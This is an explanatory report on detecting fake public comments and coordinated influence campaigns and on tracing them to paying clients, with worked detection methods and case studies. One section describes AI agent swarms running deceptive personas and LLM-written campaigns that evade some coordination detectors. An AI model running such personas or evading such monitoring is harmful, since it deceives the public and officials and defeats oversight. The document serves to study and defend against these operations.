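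Detectors could still help an agency compare batches of comments. If one flagged 90% of the letters from an advocacy platform and 30% of the rest, the platform's letters probably involved more AI. This comparison could test a vendor's denial, such as CiviClick's statement that it used no AI in the South Coast campaign. To find out whether the signatures were genuine, the agency would have to ask the signatories.

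### Asking the signatories

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, drew random samples of comments from 2013 to 2017 and sent two questions to the email address on each comment. The survey went to more than 10,000 people, according to Reg Report's *Did you say that?* (2019). GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2021) estimated that, depending on the agency, between 48% and 87% of commenters with email addresses had submitted their comments and between 5% and 30% had not. The margin of error was nine percentage points or less.

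A survey of the people named on comments can miss much of the fraud. GAO's podcast transcript *Public Comments In Federal Rulemaking* reports that, of the people who answered a survey about the 2017 net neutrality comments, 63% said they had submitted them, 24% said they had not and 13% could not remember. New York's attorney general found that about 80% of the comments were fake. Both findings can be right, because an invented person with an invented email address can't answer a survey. At eight of the ten agencies GAO studied, most comments had no email address.

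An overall average can also hide one bad campaign among several honest ones. In 2017 Startup Policy Lab asked a random sample of 450,000 net neutrality commenters whether they had submitted the comments under their names. Among those who replied, 88% of the supposed supporters of repeal said no, compared with 4% of the supposed opponents, according to Techdirt's *Two Separate Studies Show That The Vast Majority Of People Who Said* (2017). The 4% may be too low, because the California student's 7.7 million comments against repeal came from made-up people, who could not reply to a survey. An agency should therefore sample each campaign separately and not rely on replies alone.

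### The 172 letters

The South Coast air district tried a similar check. Its staff looked at language patterns and metadata in the emails before contacting some of the supposed senders, according to Planning Magazine. They wrote to 172 people, but only five replied, and three of those disowned their letters.

Three out of five is 60%, but five replies are too few to establish the rate for the whole batch. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 15% to 95%. If 15% of the letters were false, about one in 40 random samples of five would still include three or more false ones.

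Even that range assumes that the people who replied were typical. Someone who learns that a stranger has used their name has a good reason to reply, while someone who sent a letter months ago may not bother, which would make the share of denials too high. But invented senders can't reply, which would make it too low. The share of false letters among the 172 could be anywhere from less than 2%, if all 167 people who didn't reply had sent theirs, to 99%, if none had.

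A district spokesperson told Takemura that the replies did not support a definitive conclusion about the whole batch. Associations of California's cities and counties were less careful. They told legislators that "many" of the supposed senders had disowned the messages, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

The replies would support a more modest conclusion if staff had picked the 172 letters at random, but the published accounts don't establish that they did. Three denials in a random sample of 172 would imply at least 70 or so disowned letters among the 20,000, even if everyone who didn't reply had really written theirs.

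To settle the question, the district could draw 400 of the campaign's letters at random and keep contacting the people named until most had answered. Email alone won't work, because at the response rate the district got, 400 answers would require nearly 14,000 emails. An operator who controls the email address on a forged letter could also reply that the letter is genuine. Staff should look up phone numbers and postal addresses in an independent source, such as the voter roll, and try each person several times.

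An agency should show people the letter sent in their name and ask whether they sent it, allowed somebody else to send it, or can't remember. It should ask quickly, because forgetting becomes a more plausible explanation every month. Williams suggested that the North Carolina residents had forgotten their emails. Asking the same questions about a sample of letters on the same rules that did not come through CiviClick would show how often genuine senders forget.

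Suppose 320 of the 400 people answer and 192 of them say they never agreed to a letter. Between 48% and 68% of the sampled letters would then be false, depending on how many of the 80 who did not answer had agreed to theirs. Sampling error would widen that range by about five percentage points at each end, but any figure in it would mean thousands of false letters. If only six people denied their letters, mass forgery would be unlikely unless most of the nonrespondents were invented, and staff could check whether they existed. CiviClick could help by supplying its records for the 400 names, including when each person visited the page and what text they approved.

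### Checking identity in advance

Agencies could also verify people before accepting their comments. According to GAO, US law does not require federal agencies to collect or check commenters' identities, and agencies have to consider a comment's content regardless of who sent it. Even existing checks may go unused. Pew Research Center (2017) found that only 3% of the 21.7 million net neutrality comments had definitely gone through the FCC's email validation.

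The lightest check is a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that should be easy for people and hard for software. Weiss recommended CAPTCHAs as a quick first step but acknowledged that attackers find ways around them and that they are difficult for some people with disabilities. They also don't check whether people give their own names. Washington State's legislature has a CAPTCHA on the page where residents register support for or opposition to bills, but in 2026 a group alleged that somebody had added fake opponents of a proposed income tax on high earners, according to GeekWire. Republicans replied that the legislature blocks bots, but that would not stop a person from typing in somebody else's name. April Berg, the Democrat who chairs the state House's finance committee, said in *Finance Chair April Berg on Public Comment Manipulation on the Millionaire’s Tax* (Washington State House Democrats, 2026) that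 people had reported this kind of impersonation.

Sending a code to a commenter's email address or phone can confirm that they control it, but not that the name on the comment is theirs. A verification costs 26 cents on the market for fake American accounts, so 10,000 letters would cost Ostrel at least $2,600, which a well-funded campaign could afford. But the agency would see which comments shared a phone number, and Weiss points out that the stored details would leave a trail for investigators.

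Requiring official identity documents would stop most false signatures, but it would also put off honest people. An employee who objects to a rule their employer supports may have good reason to stay anonymous. Federal agencies told GAO they feared identity checks would discourage comments. California's open-meetings law for local government lets people comment under an alias. The campaign group Oakland Privacy argued against SB 1159 partly because officials could not reliably identify human comments without invading people's privacy.

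Identity checks can also make it harder for real people to comment. Kelly Hickler, a planning consultant, told Planning Magazine that online comments had opened the process to carers, shift workers and people with disabilities. A demanding login could exclude some of them again, and Hickler warned that fear of data leaks may keep others away. Hickler prefers small checks, such as asking for a ZIP code. These protect privacy, but anybody with a stolen address list could pass them.

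How much checking is worthwhile depends on how the agency uses the number of comments. A federal agency that has to answer arguments gains little from knowing who made them. A local board that treats letters as a sign of what its constituents want has more reason to check, but it could still accept every comment and count the verified ones separately. Nader Afzalan, who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests letting people comment anonymously after somebody has validated them. A clerk could do this by checking a person's address and passing on only the comment and the ZIP code.

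The South Coast district is considering a secure portal and human verification for all comments. Random audits would burden fewer people. The agency could announce that it will contact 100 of the signatories within two weeks whenever an organisation submits more than 1,000 letters. Forging signatures would then be much riskier, and people who write on their own behalf would not have to prove who they are.

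## Which methods for finding coordinated accounts carry over from state operations?

Investigators of social media campaigns look for groups of accounts that behave too much alike to be independent, because the person behind a single account can be hard to verify. An agency can write to the people who signed a letter, but a shopper can't easily check that a homeowner complaining about a broken heat pump exists. Investigators have tested these methods mostly on political campaigns, many of them run by governments.

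*A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes a toolkit that searches for coordination by looking for accounts that repost the same message, publish identical or similar text, share the same link, or reply to the same post. Other methods compare images, posting times or account creation dates. A single match is weak evidence of coordination, since thousands of strangers share the same news story every day.

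### Building a coordination network

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes a general method that works with almost any of these signs. The investigator connects each account to the items it shared, gives rare items more weight, calculates how similar each pair of accounts is, and keeps only the links between the most similar accounts. Accounts that remain connected form a cluster.

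Suppose four accounts, A to D, have posted about the efficiency standard that Ostrel wants to stop, and each has shared a few links, none more than once. A common formula for the weight of a link is ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that shared the link.

| Link | Shared by | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| National news story about the rule | A, B, C, D | ln(1 + 4/4) = 0.69 |
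| Hot Water for All's petition | A, B | ln(1 + 4/2) = 1.10 |
| Little-read blog post about heat pumps | A, B | ln(1 + 4/2) = 1.10 |
| Football report | B | ln(1 + 4/1) = 1.61 |
| Guide to rebates | C | ln(1 + 4/1) = 1.61 |
| Recipe | D | ln(1 + 4/1) = 1.61 |

Each account is now a list of weights, with a zero for every link it didn't share. The usual measure of similarity between two lists is the cosine. To calculate it, multiply the two accounts' weights for each link and add up the results, then divide by the product of the two lists' lengths. (The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared weights.)

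A and B share three links, so the top of the fraction is 0.69² + 1.10² + 1.10², or about 2.9. A's length is 1.70 and B's, which includes the football report, is 2.34. Their similarity is 2.9 ÷ (1.70 × 2.34) = 0.73. The table compares this with the similarities of the other pairs, and with the result if every link had counted equally.

| Pair | Similarity, all links equal | Similarity, rare links weighted |
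|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| A and C, A and D | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| B and C, B and D | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| C and D | 0.50 | 0.16 |

If the investigator keeps pairs that score at least 0.5, only A and B remain connected, and they form the only cluster. Without the weights, C and D would have formed a second cluster, although all they have in common is a story that everybody shared. A fifth account that scored at least 0.5 with B would join A and B's cluster even if it had nothing in common with A.

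The cut-off is much stricter on real data. When Pacheco and colleagues compared accounts by what they reposted, they kept only the top 0.5% of connections and ignored accounts with fewer than ten reposts. A and B have shared far too little to judge by that standard.

### Similar accounts may be innocent

Matching accounts by their hashtags detects coordination, which is often honest. In tweets from around the time of the 2018 US midterm elections, Pacheco and colleagues looked for accounts that posted the same sequence of hashtags on the same day. The largest cluster on the day they illustrate had 404 accounts, all posting through an app called Backfire Trump, which sent the president a tweet whenever somebody died from gun violence. Another cluster, of two accounts, promoted bonuses at an online casino.

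People can also act together without an organiser. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that viral trends and memes produce similar patterns among users who have never been in contact. A comment deadline could have the same effect, because supporters and opponents of a rule have a reason to post in the last few days.

Very active accounts are another source of false alarms. Two people who share hundreds of links about home heating will overlap heavily by chance. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by estimating how similar two accounts would be if they had picked their items at random. The researchers hold constant how active each account is and roughly how popular each item is, simulate 100,000 random comparisons, and count how often the simulated similarity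 is at least as high as the real one.

The correction makes a large difference. In data from a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts had almost the same similarity, about 0.74. Chance produced a similarity that high less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the more active pair. The 0.73 similarity between A and B would therefore mean little unless we knew how much else they had posted.

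Silva and colleagues tested the method on nine datasets of accounts that platforms had tied to state operations. On average, the best version ranked an account from an operation as more suspicious than an ordinary account about 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Its performance ranged from almost perfect on one Venezuelan operation to worse than guessing on one of the Iranian ones. The datasets contain only operations that a platform had already caught, which may be easier to find than the rest.

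### Campaigns for companies

Pacheco and colleagues found commercial manipulation by searching for accounts that tweeted about cryptocurrencies in the same half-hour periods. Some clusters of these accounts seemed to be promoting a coin to raise its price so that its owners could sell. In one week of December 2017, the prices of three coins rose after bursts of synchronised tweets, though such volatile prices could have risen anyway. Some other clusters were coordinated advertising. So there is no obvious reason for the method to work less well on fake accounts run by a company's agency than on a government's, if the accounts post often.

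Many commercial campaigns don't look like that. A short campaign is hard to detect if each account does very little. Silva and colleagues required at least ten relevant posts and ten different items per account, and only about half of the accounts in the nine state operations qualified. In one Iranian operation, 227 of 2,519 did. The hashtag search worked within a single day, but only on accounts that posted at least five times. Ostrel's two hundred fake homeowners, with 50 posts each, could leave enough evidence in a few weeks, but two thousand accounts with five posts each probably would not.

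Letters to agencies are an extreme case because someone who signs only one has no pattern of behaviour to compare. Investigators can instead compare how the letters arrived, as reporters did with the upload records in the net neutrality docket.

Account creation dates can connect accounts that have barely posted, such as two hundred that a contractor opens in one week. But agencies can buy older accounts, and the operators in Yantai used accounts registered to real people. An honest group that asks its members to join a platform would also produce a cluster of new accounts.

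### Real people with scripts

Recruited supporters are a harder problem because their accounts are genuine. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) calls one version of this "cyborg propaganda". An organiser sends an instruction through an app, and a language model turns it into a different message for each member, in a style that suits that person. The members approve the messages and post them from their own accounts. Readers see posts from real people and wrongly think that those people spoke independently.

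Most of the paper's evidence is political, and some comes from vendors' marketing. But the paper cites reporting on LogiVote, a platform that sells this service and has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. It also argues that developers can sell such tools openly to companies. A firm that recruits Ostrel's customers by text message could work in much the same way.

Bot-detection software will find nothing wrong with these accounts. A coordination network might still group them if they post at the same time or share the same link, as it did with the users of Backfire Trump, but it can't show whether the users knew who was behind the campaign. Kunst and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may be willing allies who pool their influence because they aren't heard individually. Platforms may also decide not to act. The paper cites research showing that Meta has narrowed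 its definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour towards "adversarial threat actors", which leaves out many organised campaigns by people using their own names.

The recruitment is easier to find than the posts. Thousands of people get the same text message, and any of them can show it to a reporter, as happened with Neighbors for Strong Communities. Kunst and colleagues point out that the companies behind these apps sell them openly and depend on app stores to reach recruits, so these companies are easier to regulate than a covert network of bots.

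Paid influencers are also real people, and there are usually few of them. If five influencers attack a heat pump and link to the same shop, a coordination network may connect them. The network would look the same for five honest reviewers who earn commission from the shop. The deception is the undisclosed payment for the attack, and the posts don't show it.

Outsiders can't analyse private emails to officials unless somebody releases them. The Bay Area emails became public only through a records request. Officials can see when each email arrived and which server sent it, but an advocacy platform may send honest and forged letters from the same server within the same minute.

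### Shared hosting and agencies

Websites often leave better evidence than social media accounts. For example, Anthropic connected LKM's supposedly independent news sites because they shared hosting and published articles at nearly the same time. The same approach should work on a network of front groups, whoever is funding the network.

An agency may also have honest clients. If the firm behind Hot Water for All also hosts a bakery's website and a trade association's newsletter, an investigator can reasonably conclude that one firm set up all three, but not that the bakery is a front group. A government troll farm presumably does less ordinary work, so this confusion is less likely. Sites that use the same large hosting company may have no connection, so an investigator also needs to look at registration dates, publishing times or administrators.

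### The Online Operations Kill Chain

Investigators at different organisations see different parts of a campaign. The Online Operations Kill Chain gives them a shared list of the steps an operation may take, so that they can combine what they know and find the earliest point at which someone could have stopped it. Nimmo and Hutchins (2023), in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, based it on the abuses that Meta's investigators regularly deal with, from spying to scams. It has ten phases, shown here with what Ostrel's contractor might do in each:

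1. Acquiring assets: register a website and obtain accounts.
2. Disguising assets: invent Hot Water for All and give the accounts homeowners' names and photographs.
3. Gathering information: find out which officials are undecided.
4. Coordinating and planning: circulate talking points and a posting schedule.
5. Testing platform defences: see which posts a platform removes.
6. Evading detection: take repeated steps to keep the accounts hidden.
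7. Indiscriminate engagement: publish complaints without trying to reach anyone in particular.
8. Targeted engagement: email officials, or reply to people who are shopping for a water heater.
9. Compromising assets: break into other people's accounts, which this campaign would have no need to do.
10. Enabling longevity: replace accounts that the platform has closed.

The phase-based model suits commercial campaigns because it covers email, websites and offline activity as well as social media, and it allows for operations that skip phases. In one of its worked examples, a Russian site called PeaceData advertised for freelance writers in 2020 and paid them through PayPal without telling them whom they worked for. Much of the same description would fit an agency that hires subcontractors to write for a front group.

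The model would be most useful where the evidence is split among several organisations. The air district has the letters, a social media platform has the accounts, and an AI company may have the drafts. If the platform recognised a combination of email provider and profile picture from an earlier campaign, it could remove the homeowner accounts before they posted anything.

But most of these steps are also part of ordinary campaigning. Earthjustice also needed a web page, some planning and a way to reach officials when it organised its message drive in the Bay Area. Hot Water for All differs mainly in the second phase, the disguise, so an investigator who finds eight of the ten phases has not necessarily found a deception. The model also excludes, by design, anything that investigators can only guess at, such as an operation's strategic goal, and it has no separate phase for a client hiring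 an operator.

Agencies also make it harder to tell where one operation ends and another begins. Nimmo and Hutchins suggest treating an operation as new if it has changed most of its procedures for acquiring and disguising assets. If an agency uses the same two hundred fake homeowners for eight clients, all eight campaigns would count as one operation under that rule. That is sensible for a platform that wants to remove the accounts, but a company that has been smeared would want to know which client ordered the smear.

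### When language models run the accounts

All these comparisons depend on coordinated accounts resembling each other more than unrelated accounts do. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in January 2026) warns that AI could remove much of that similarity. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they say, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human supervision and can operate across platforms.

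The article is a forecast and does not test any detector. Parts of it have already come true, since one of the operators Anthropic caught in 2025 was using Claude to run its personas. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) goes further and argues that such manipulation is "fundamentally difficult to detect", partly because the agents are hard to tell from people. Its simulations show agents shifting beliefs, but they do not show that the agents would evade every detector.

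Another simulation found that AI agents running a campaign leave plenty of traces. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) placed ten agents promoting a political candidate among 40 ordinary agents, all run by language models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the campaign agents' reposts had a similarity of 0.28, against 0.11 for the ordinary agents. This rose to 0.31 when the campaign agents knew who their teammates were, and to 0.35 when they also discussed strategy. Their posts were also much more alike in meaning, at about 0.9 against 0.6.

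So agents that share a goal may coordinate visibly without anyone telling them how. But the experiment used a tiny artificial network and ran each version three times, and the agents' task was to spread a hashtag rather than to stay hidden.

For the most informative test, reported in *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) collected messages from 195 public Telegram channels about the conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran. They then added fictional campaigns of 5 to 20 channels written by a language model, so they knew which channels a detector should find.

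Detectors for identical text, shared links and synchronised posting each worked very well on campaigns that left that trace and were useless on the others. The swarm article was right to warn about this. A detector that compared the meaning of posts did much better, separating every campaign that posted its message frequently from the real channels, even when the campaign was half in Russian and half in English.

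Quieter campaigns were harder to detect. The detector still ranked their channels above most real ones, but an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one campaign channel. At a threshold low enough to catch 80% of the channels in the hardest campaign, the detector also flagged about 17% of the real ones. It wrongly flagged 30% of channels devoted to alternative views of geopolitics, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels, and none of the eight Israeli ones. Channels that relay the same sources look coordinated, and members of a trade association who repost its press releases probably would too.

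Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran campaigns inside a simulated Telegram where a language model wrote for every channel. All the detectors failed there because the simulated ordinary channels were about 40 times more alike in meaning than the real ones, so the campaign did not stand out. Real users will probably never be that uniform, but the result suggests that detection will get harder as more honest people let AI write their posts. Some of the simulated channels also picked up the campaign's message and repeated it in their own words, and the detector flagged several of them as part of the campaign. A real homeowner persuaded by Ostrel's fake ones could be mistaken for a fake in the same way.

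Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms monitor continuously for statistically unlikely coordination and let outsiders audit the results. They admit that operators will adapt and that genuine grassroots movements can look similar. The uneven errors on Telegram are a good argument for the audits, but few outsiders could currently carry them out. A member of the team behind the swarm article wrote in an essay carried by Stuff, *swarms of ai bots can sway people* (2026), that researchers have lost access to the platform data they would need.

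### What carries over

The table applies each method to the kinds of campaign companies run. "Carries over" means the method should work about as well as it does on a state operation. Coordination networks are far from perfect even on state operations.

| Type of campaign | Timing, links and images | Account opening dates | Shared hosting | Kill chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts that post often | Carries over: the traces are the same | In part: bought accounts have older dates | Carries over if the accounts promote the operator's own sites | Carries over: most phases apply |
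| Short campaign with few posts per account | Fails: too little behaviour to compare | Carries over: accounts need not have posted | Carries over: a new site already has a host | Carries over: operations can skip phases |
| Real people recruited by text message | In part: may find the campaign, but not whether it was honest | Fails: the accounts are genuine | In part: may connect the sign-up page to an operator | In part: the sponsor is disguised, but the people are not |
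| Paid influencers | In part: honest reviewers may share the same links | Fails: the accounts are genuine | Fails: they post on their own channels | In part: covers recruiting them, but not who ordered it |
| Private email to officials | Fails: outsiders can't see it, and most people write once | Fails: there is usually no account to date | In part: recipients can see the sending server | Carries over: email is targeted engagement |
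| Agency with honest and deceptive clients | In part: reused accounts connect campaigns, but not to a client | In part: may show a common operator, but not a client | In part: finds the agency's sites, but not which are deceptive | In part: several clients may look like one operation |

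## How can a campaign be traced to the company that paid for it?

Shared hosting, matching posts and reused accounts can lead an investigator to the agency that ran a campaign, but rarely to the agency's client. If a platform removed the fake homeowner accounts that posted for Hot Water for All, the platform's records might identify the firm that controlled them. The name of the client, Ostrel, would probably appear only in that firm's contracts, invoices and emails.

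Threat reports usually identify the operator but not the client. In *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, Pamment and Smith (2022) examined 520 entries in a database of platform takedowns, about two thirds of which included an attribution. Public relations, marketing and communications companies made up 21% of those attributions, more than any other category, while governments made up 7%. The companies had probably worked for a government, a party or a private client that the platform did not name. Pamment and Smith concluded that only evidence from outside the platforms, such as "financial trails or private communications", could confirm who the client was.

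### What each kind of evidence proves

Pamment and Smith's report, a joint project of a NATO-accredited research centre and a European one, also sets out a framework that sorts evidence into technical traces, the behaviour of accounts, and context, which includes the messages and who gains from them. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) adopts a modified version, and *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations*, by Smith, Pamment and colleagues, tests the original on real cases. The table applies the framework to Ostrel's campaign, with a separate row for money and messages.

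| Evidence | Example | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | The public affairs firm registered Hot Water for All's website | Which firm set up the site | Who hired the firm |
| Behavioural | The fake homeowners all promoted the same bank last year | One operator probably runs the accounts | Who the client was in either year |
| Contextual | The posts attack heat pumps and the efficiency standard | Whose interests the campaign serves | Which of those parties paid, if any |
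| Financial records and private messages | The firm sent Ostrel an invoice for "grassroots support" | Ostrel paid the firm | Whether Ostrel knew the supporters were fake |

In private campaigns, payments should be a separate category of evidence, because they are usually the only evidence that identifies the client. Pamment and Smith put "economic ties" under technical evidence, with web domains and internet addresses, and Microsoft does much the same. That may be reasonable for a state operation, where the operator is often a government body or a firm with a known sponsor.

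The framework also distinguishes between open sources, a platform's own data and classified intelligence. Intelligence agencies can intercept messages and trace payments, but they need a legal reason to investigate. They also tend to concentrate on a few persistent threats to national security, so they are unlikely to help with a commercial dispute, such as one over water heaters.

Examining the political context was one of the two most common kinds of analysis in the 59 research reports that Pamment and Smith reviewed. It appeared in 83% of them, while only 15% included a check of who owned a website. Context is most useful for identifying a sponsor when the messages closely follow a government's known position. A private sponsor's messages may have nothing to do with its business. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than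 300 online advertising campaigns for the US midterm elections. (A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.) AI investors paid for an advertisement praising a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's political movement, and for another calling a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior", so readers could not have identified the sponsors from the slogans.

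An investigator who has identified a client still has to decide whether to publish the name. Pamment and Smith include a legal and ethical assessment of that decision in their framework because a false accusation can lead to a lawsuit. They also note that advertising revenue can affect a platform's decision. A platform might hesitate to expose a client that is also a large advertiser.

### Why it isn't enough to ask who benefits

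Suppose Ostrel, four other makers of gas heaters, a gas utility and their trade association would all profit if the efficiency standard failed. If each were equally likely to have paid for the letters, the chance that Ostrel did would be one in seven. They might also have shared the cost, as the broadband companies did in 2017. A smear against Kelvane would be just as hard to trace, because all of Kelvane's competitors would gain from it.

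A campaign may be intended to harm the party it appears to help. Lead Left PAC, a group that spent money in Democratic primaries in 2026, listed a Staples shop with a virtual mailbox service as its address, according to NOTUS. Its website's code contained a reference to WinRed, the main Republican fundraising platform. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group that filed a complaint, suspected that the PAC was helping Democrats who would be easier to beat in the general election. The code supports that suspicion but does not identify the donor. A company could similarly run a crude campaign in a rival's favour and wait for somebody to expose it.

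Some campaigns have no client. In the Yantai case, police concluded that the people attacking carmakers wanted payments from the platform. Pamment and Smith describe a hypothetical platform that traces a set of clickbait accounts to one user with high confidence. The investigation is then complete, and looking further for a sponsor would waste time.

States also run campaigns against companies. The fake Twitter accounts that criticised Lynas, the Australian rare-earth miner, in 2022 posed as Texans worried about the health and environmental effects of its planned plant, SC Media reported. They used photographs of real protests against Lynas in Malaysia. An investigator who considered only motive might have suspected a rival mining company or a local group that opposed the plant.

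The security firm Mandiant instead connected the accounts to Dragonbridge, a network of thousands of fake accounts it had followed since 2019, according to HSToday. The network had long promoted China's political interests, and China dominates the rare-earth market. *Pro-PRC DRAGONBRIDGE influence campaign targets Australian Rare Earths mining company* (Mandiant, 2022) calls the campaign "pro-PRC", after the People's Republic of China, a term that indicates whose interests the campaign served but not which organisation ran it. China's embassy in Washington did not respond to a request for comment, according to Insurance Journal's *China Digital Campaign Used Social Media to Target Mining Firms* (2022).

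CyberScoop's *Chinese influence operation aimed to protect Beijing’s stake in rare earth mining* reported that the posts failed to start any protests in the United States. Lynas learned of the posts only from Mandiant, but it then used the finding in Malaysia. Malay Mail's *Lynas claims it is target of social media disinformation campaign* (2022) reports the company's statement along with a claim that Malaysian activists against Lynas "were not driven by actual community or environmental concerns". Fake accounts that copy photographs of a protest are not evidence that the protesters were insincere, and a company targeted by an operation has an interest in extending the attribution to its real critics.

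OpenAI faced a similar problem when accounts on X claimed that hackers had stolen ChatGPT users' data. Any competing AI company might have gained from the rumour, so OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) relies mainly on how the accounts behaved. The accounts spreading the rumour reposted a message that an operator, probably Chinese, had written with ChatGPT. Some of them also quoted the same unrelated post as the operator's accounts, within a few hours of each other. None of the accounts spreading the rumour seemed to have used OpenAI's models for their own posts, and OpenAI could not establish which institution the operators belonged to.

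### Rally Forge and its clients

In October 2020 Facebook took the unusual step of naming an operator's clients. Gleicher (2020) announced in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior* that Facebook had removed 202 Facebook accounts, 54 Pages and 76 Instagram accounts, which together had spent about $1.15 million on advertising. Facebook linked the activity to Rally Forge, an Arizona marketing firm that it said was working for Turning Point USA, a conservative student organisation, and Inclusive Conservation Group, which promotes hunting. Neither client was a company, but Rally Forge sold its services for profit.

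Facebook's announcement gave no evidence for either client, but researchers at Stanford University, who received most of the data from Facebook, found some evidence themselves. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Reply-Guys Go Hunting* (2020) reports that Andy Genasci, the hunting group's secretary, registered the website proudamericanhunter.com in July 2017 and that it passed to Rally Forge three months later. Rally Forge's president, Jake Hoffman, had registered a second pro-hunting site, letafricalive.org, on the same day that the firm's own website was registered. The accounts Facebook removed also included real ones belonging to Genasci and other leaders of the group.

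The researchers also had what appeared to be a grant application in which Genasci asked Safari Club International, a hunting organisation, for $264,000. It described "information operations" that the group was conducting "under the banner of irregular warfare", and named two of the Pages that Facebook later removed. A freelance writer, Jared Kukura, had published screenshots of the application without knowing that Rally Forge was involved. Stanford could not verify that the application was genuine. If it was, the client had described its own campaign in order to raise money for it.

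The fake accounts stopped tweeting in December 2018, after the midterm elections, and started again the following July, now mostly about hunting. One had posed as a democratic socialist who wanted to abolish the right to bear arms, and another as a conservative Christian. Both then tweeted enthusiastically about trophy hunting. The switch suggests that Rally Forge had a new client or a new assignment, but the website records are much better evidence of who the client was.

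In the other half of the case, Facebook seems to have named the wrong organisation. Stanford identified the client as Turning Point Action, a separate nonprofit affiliated with Turning Point USA, and InfluenceWatch's *Rally Forge* reports that Turning Point Action confirmed hiring the firm. The nonprofit's field director denied running a troll farm and described the work as "sincere political activism conducted by real people". The organisation disputed that the campaign was deceptive but did not deny being the client.

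Facebook also removed the pages of two photography businesses and a clothing company because somebody at Rally Forge owned them. Stanford did not think these businesses had taken part in the deception.

Facebook had investigated some of the same people before without publishing what it found. Just before the 2018 midterms, a page called America Progress Now ran advertisements urging left-wing voters to support Green Party candidates. Common Dreams (2021), citing The Guardian, reported that Facebook looked into the page after the election and quickly found that three men connected with Turning Point USA, including Hoffman, ran it. Facebook decided that they had broken none of its rules. Outsiders were still trying to find out who was responsible. Weintraub recalls in *Statement of Reasons of Commissioner Ellen L. Weintraub* that this was unclear when somebody complained to the Federal Election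 Commission, which oversees campaign finance. A transparency group went to court over the advertisements, according to Quartz. The men's role became public in 2021, more than two years after Facebook had discovered it.

### Undercover with Team Jorge

In 2022, three journalists from Radio France and the Israeli newspapers TheMarker and Haaretz posed as agents of an African leader who wanted to postpone or cancel an election. Several intermediaries led them to a man who called himself Jorge and offered to do the job for about 6 million euros. *Team Jorge* (Andrzejewski, 2023) describes three online meetings with Jorge and a fourth at his office in Modi'in, Israel. The reporting was part of an investigation by Forbidden Stories, a network that continues the work of murdered journalists.

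Jorge demonstrated software called AIMS that controlled more than 30,000 fake profiles on Facebook, Twitter and other sites. After he typed in a few keywords about Chad's president, it wrote ten negative tweets in 12 seconds. He claimed to have worked on 33 presidential campaigns, 27 of them successful, but the journalists could not verify this, and he gave no details of his clients.

The journalists got around this by becoming a client and asking Jorge to spread a false rumour that Emmanuel, an emu famous on the internet, had died. They had chosen the hashtag, #RIP_Emmanuel, so they could find the accounts that promoted it and look up what else those accounts had posted. This led them to about 20 other campaigns on almost every continent.

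Some of these campaigns served business interests. In 2020 the profiles smeared George Chang, a Hong Kong businessman with a large stake in a port in Panama. In 2021 they attacked the UK Health Security Agency after it began investigating a laboratory that had allegedly given about 43,000 people false negative Covid tests. The laboratory had an obvious reason to want the agency discredited, but its owner denied any link with Jorge and said it did not know he existed. Nothing in the published account contradicts this. Forbidden Stories could not always identify the clients of the campaigns it found.

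An old email identified the operator. In 2015 Alexander Nix, who ran the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, asked a colleague for Jorge's surname and company name. She replied that he was Tal Hanan, chief executive of Demoman International. Hanan denied "any wrong doing". *Hacks, Bots and Blackmail*, by OCCRP, a group of investigative reporters that took part in the project, says reporters could verify his use of only some of the tactics he described.

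Even a cooperative witness may not know who the client is, as a case in France shows. Jorge had boasted of placing a report on BFM TV about how sanctions on Russia were hurting yacht builders in Monaco. The presenter said he had followed instructions from a lobbyist, Jean-Pierre Duthion, and might have been tricked. Duthion confirmed working on the subject but refused to name his client. He said such jobs pass through intermediaries "who do not themselves know who the final client is".

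### Which routes reach the client?

The best methods give an investigator access to payment records or to messages between the client and the operator. New York obtained such evidence by subpoena in the net neutrality case, and leaked files provided it in the Samsung case. Most other methods produce only leads.

| Route | What it can show about the client | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Payments and emails that the client would rather hide | Needs an official with legal powers and the will to use them |
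| Civil discovery, in which each side in a lawsuit demands documents from the other | The same, if the case gets far enough | Needs somebody to sue, and a settlement can end it early |
| Public records request | Letters and emails that officials received | Does not normally reach a private firm's files |
| Lobbying filings | That a company paid a lobbyist or an advocacy group | Rarely show which campaign the money bought |
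| Leak | Instructions, reports and invoices | Somebody may have forged or selected the documents |
| Undercover reporting | How an operator works and what it charges | Operators may exaggerate and hide their clients' names |
| An operator's own advertising | Which campaigns the operator says it ran | Usually omits the client and overstates the results |

The easier routes are still useful because they can justify the harder ones. Matt Klink did not say who paid in his published boast about CiviClick, but he identified two parties a prosecutor could subpoena. The Bay Area records request helped reporters identify the business group that had paid for the platform, but not the source of the group's money.

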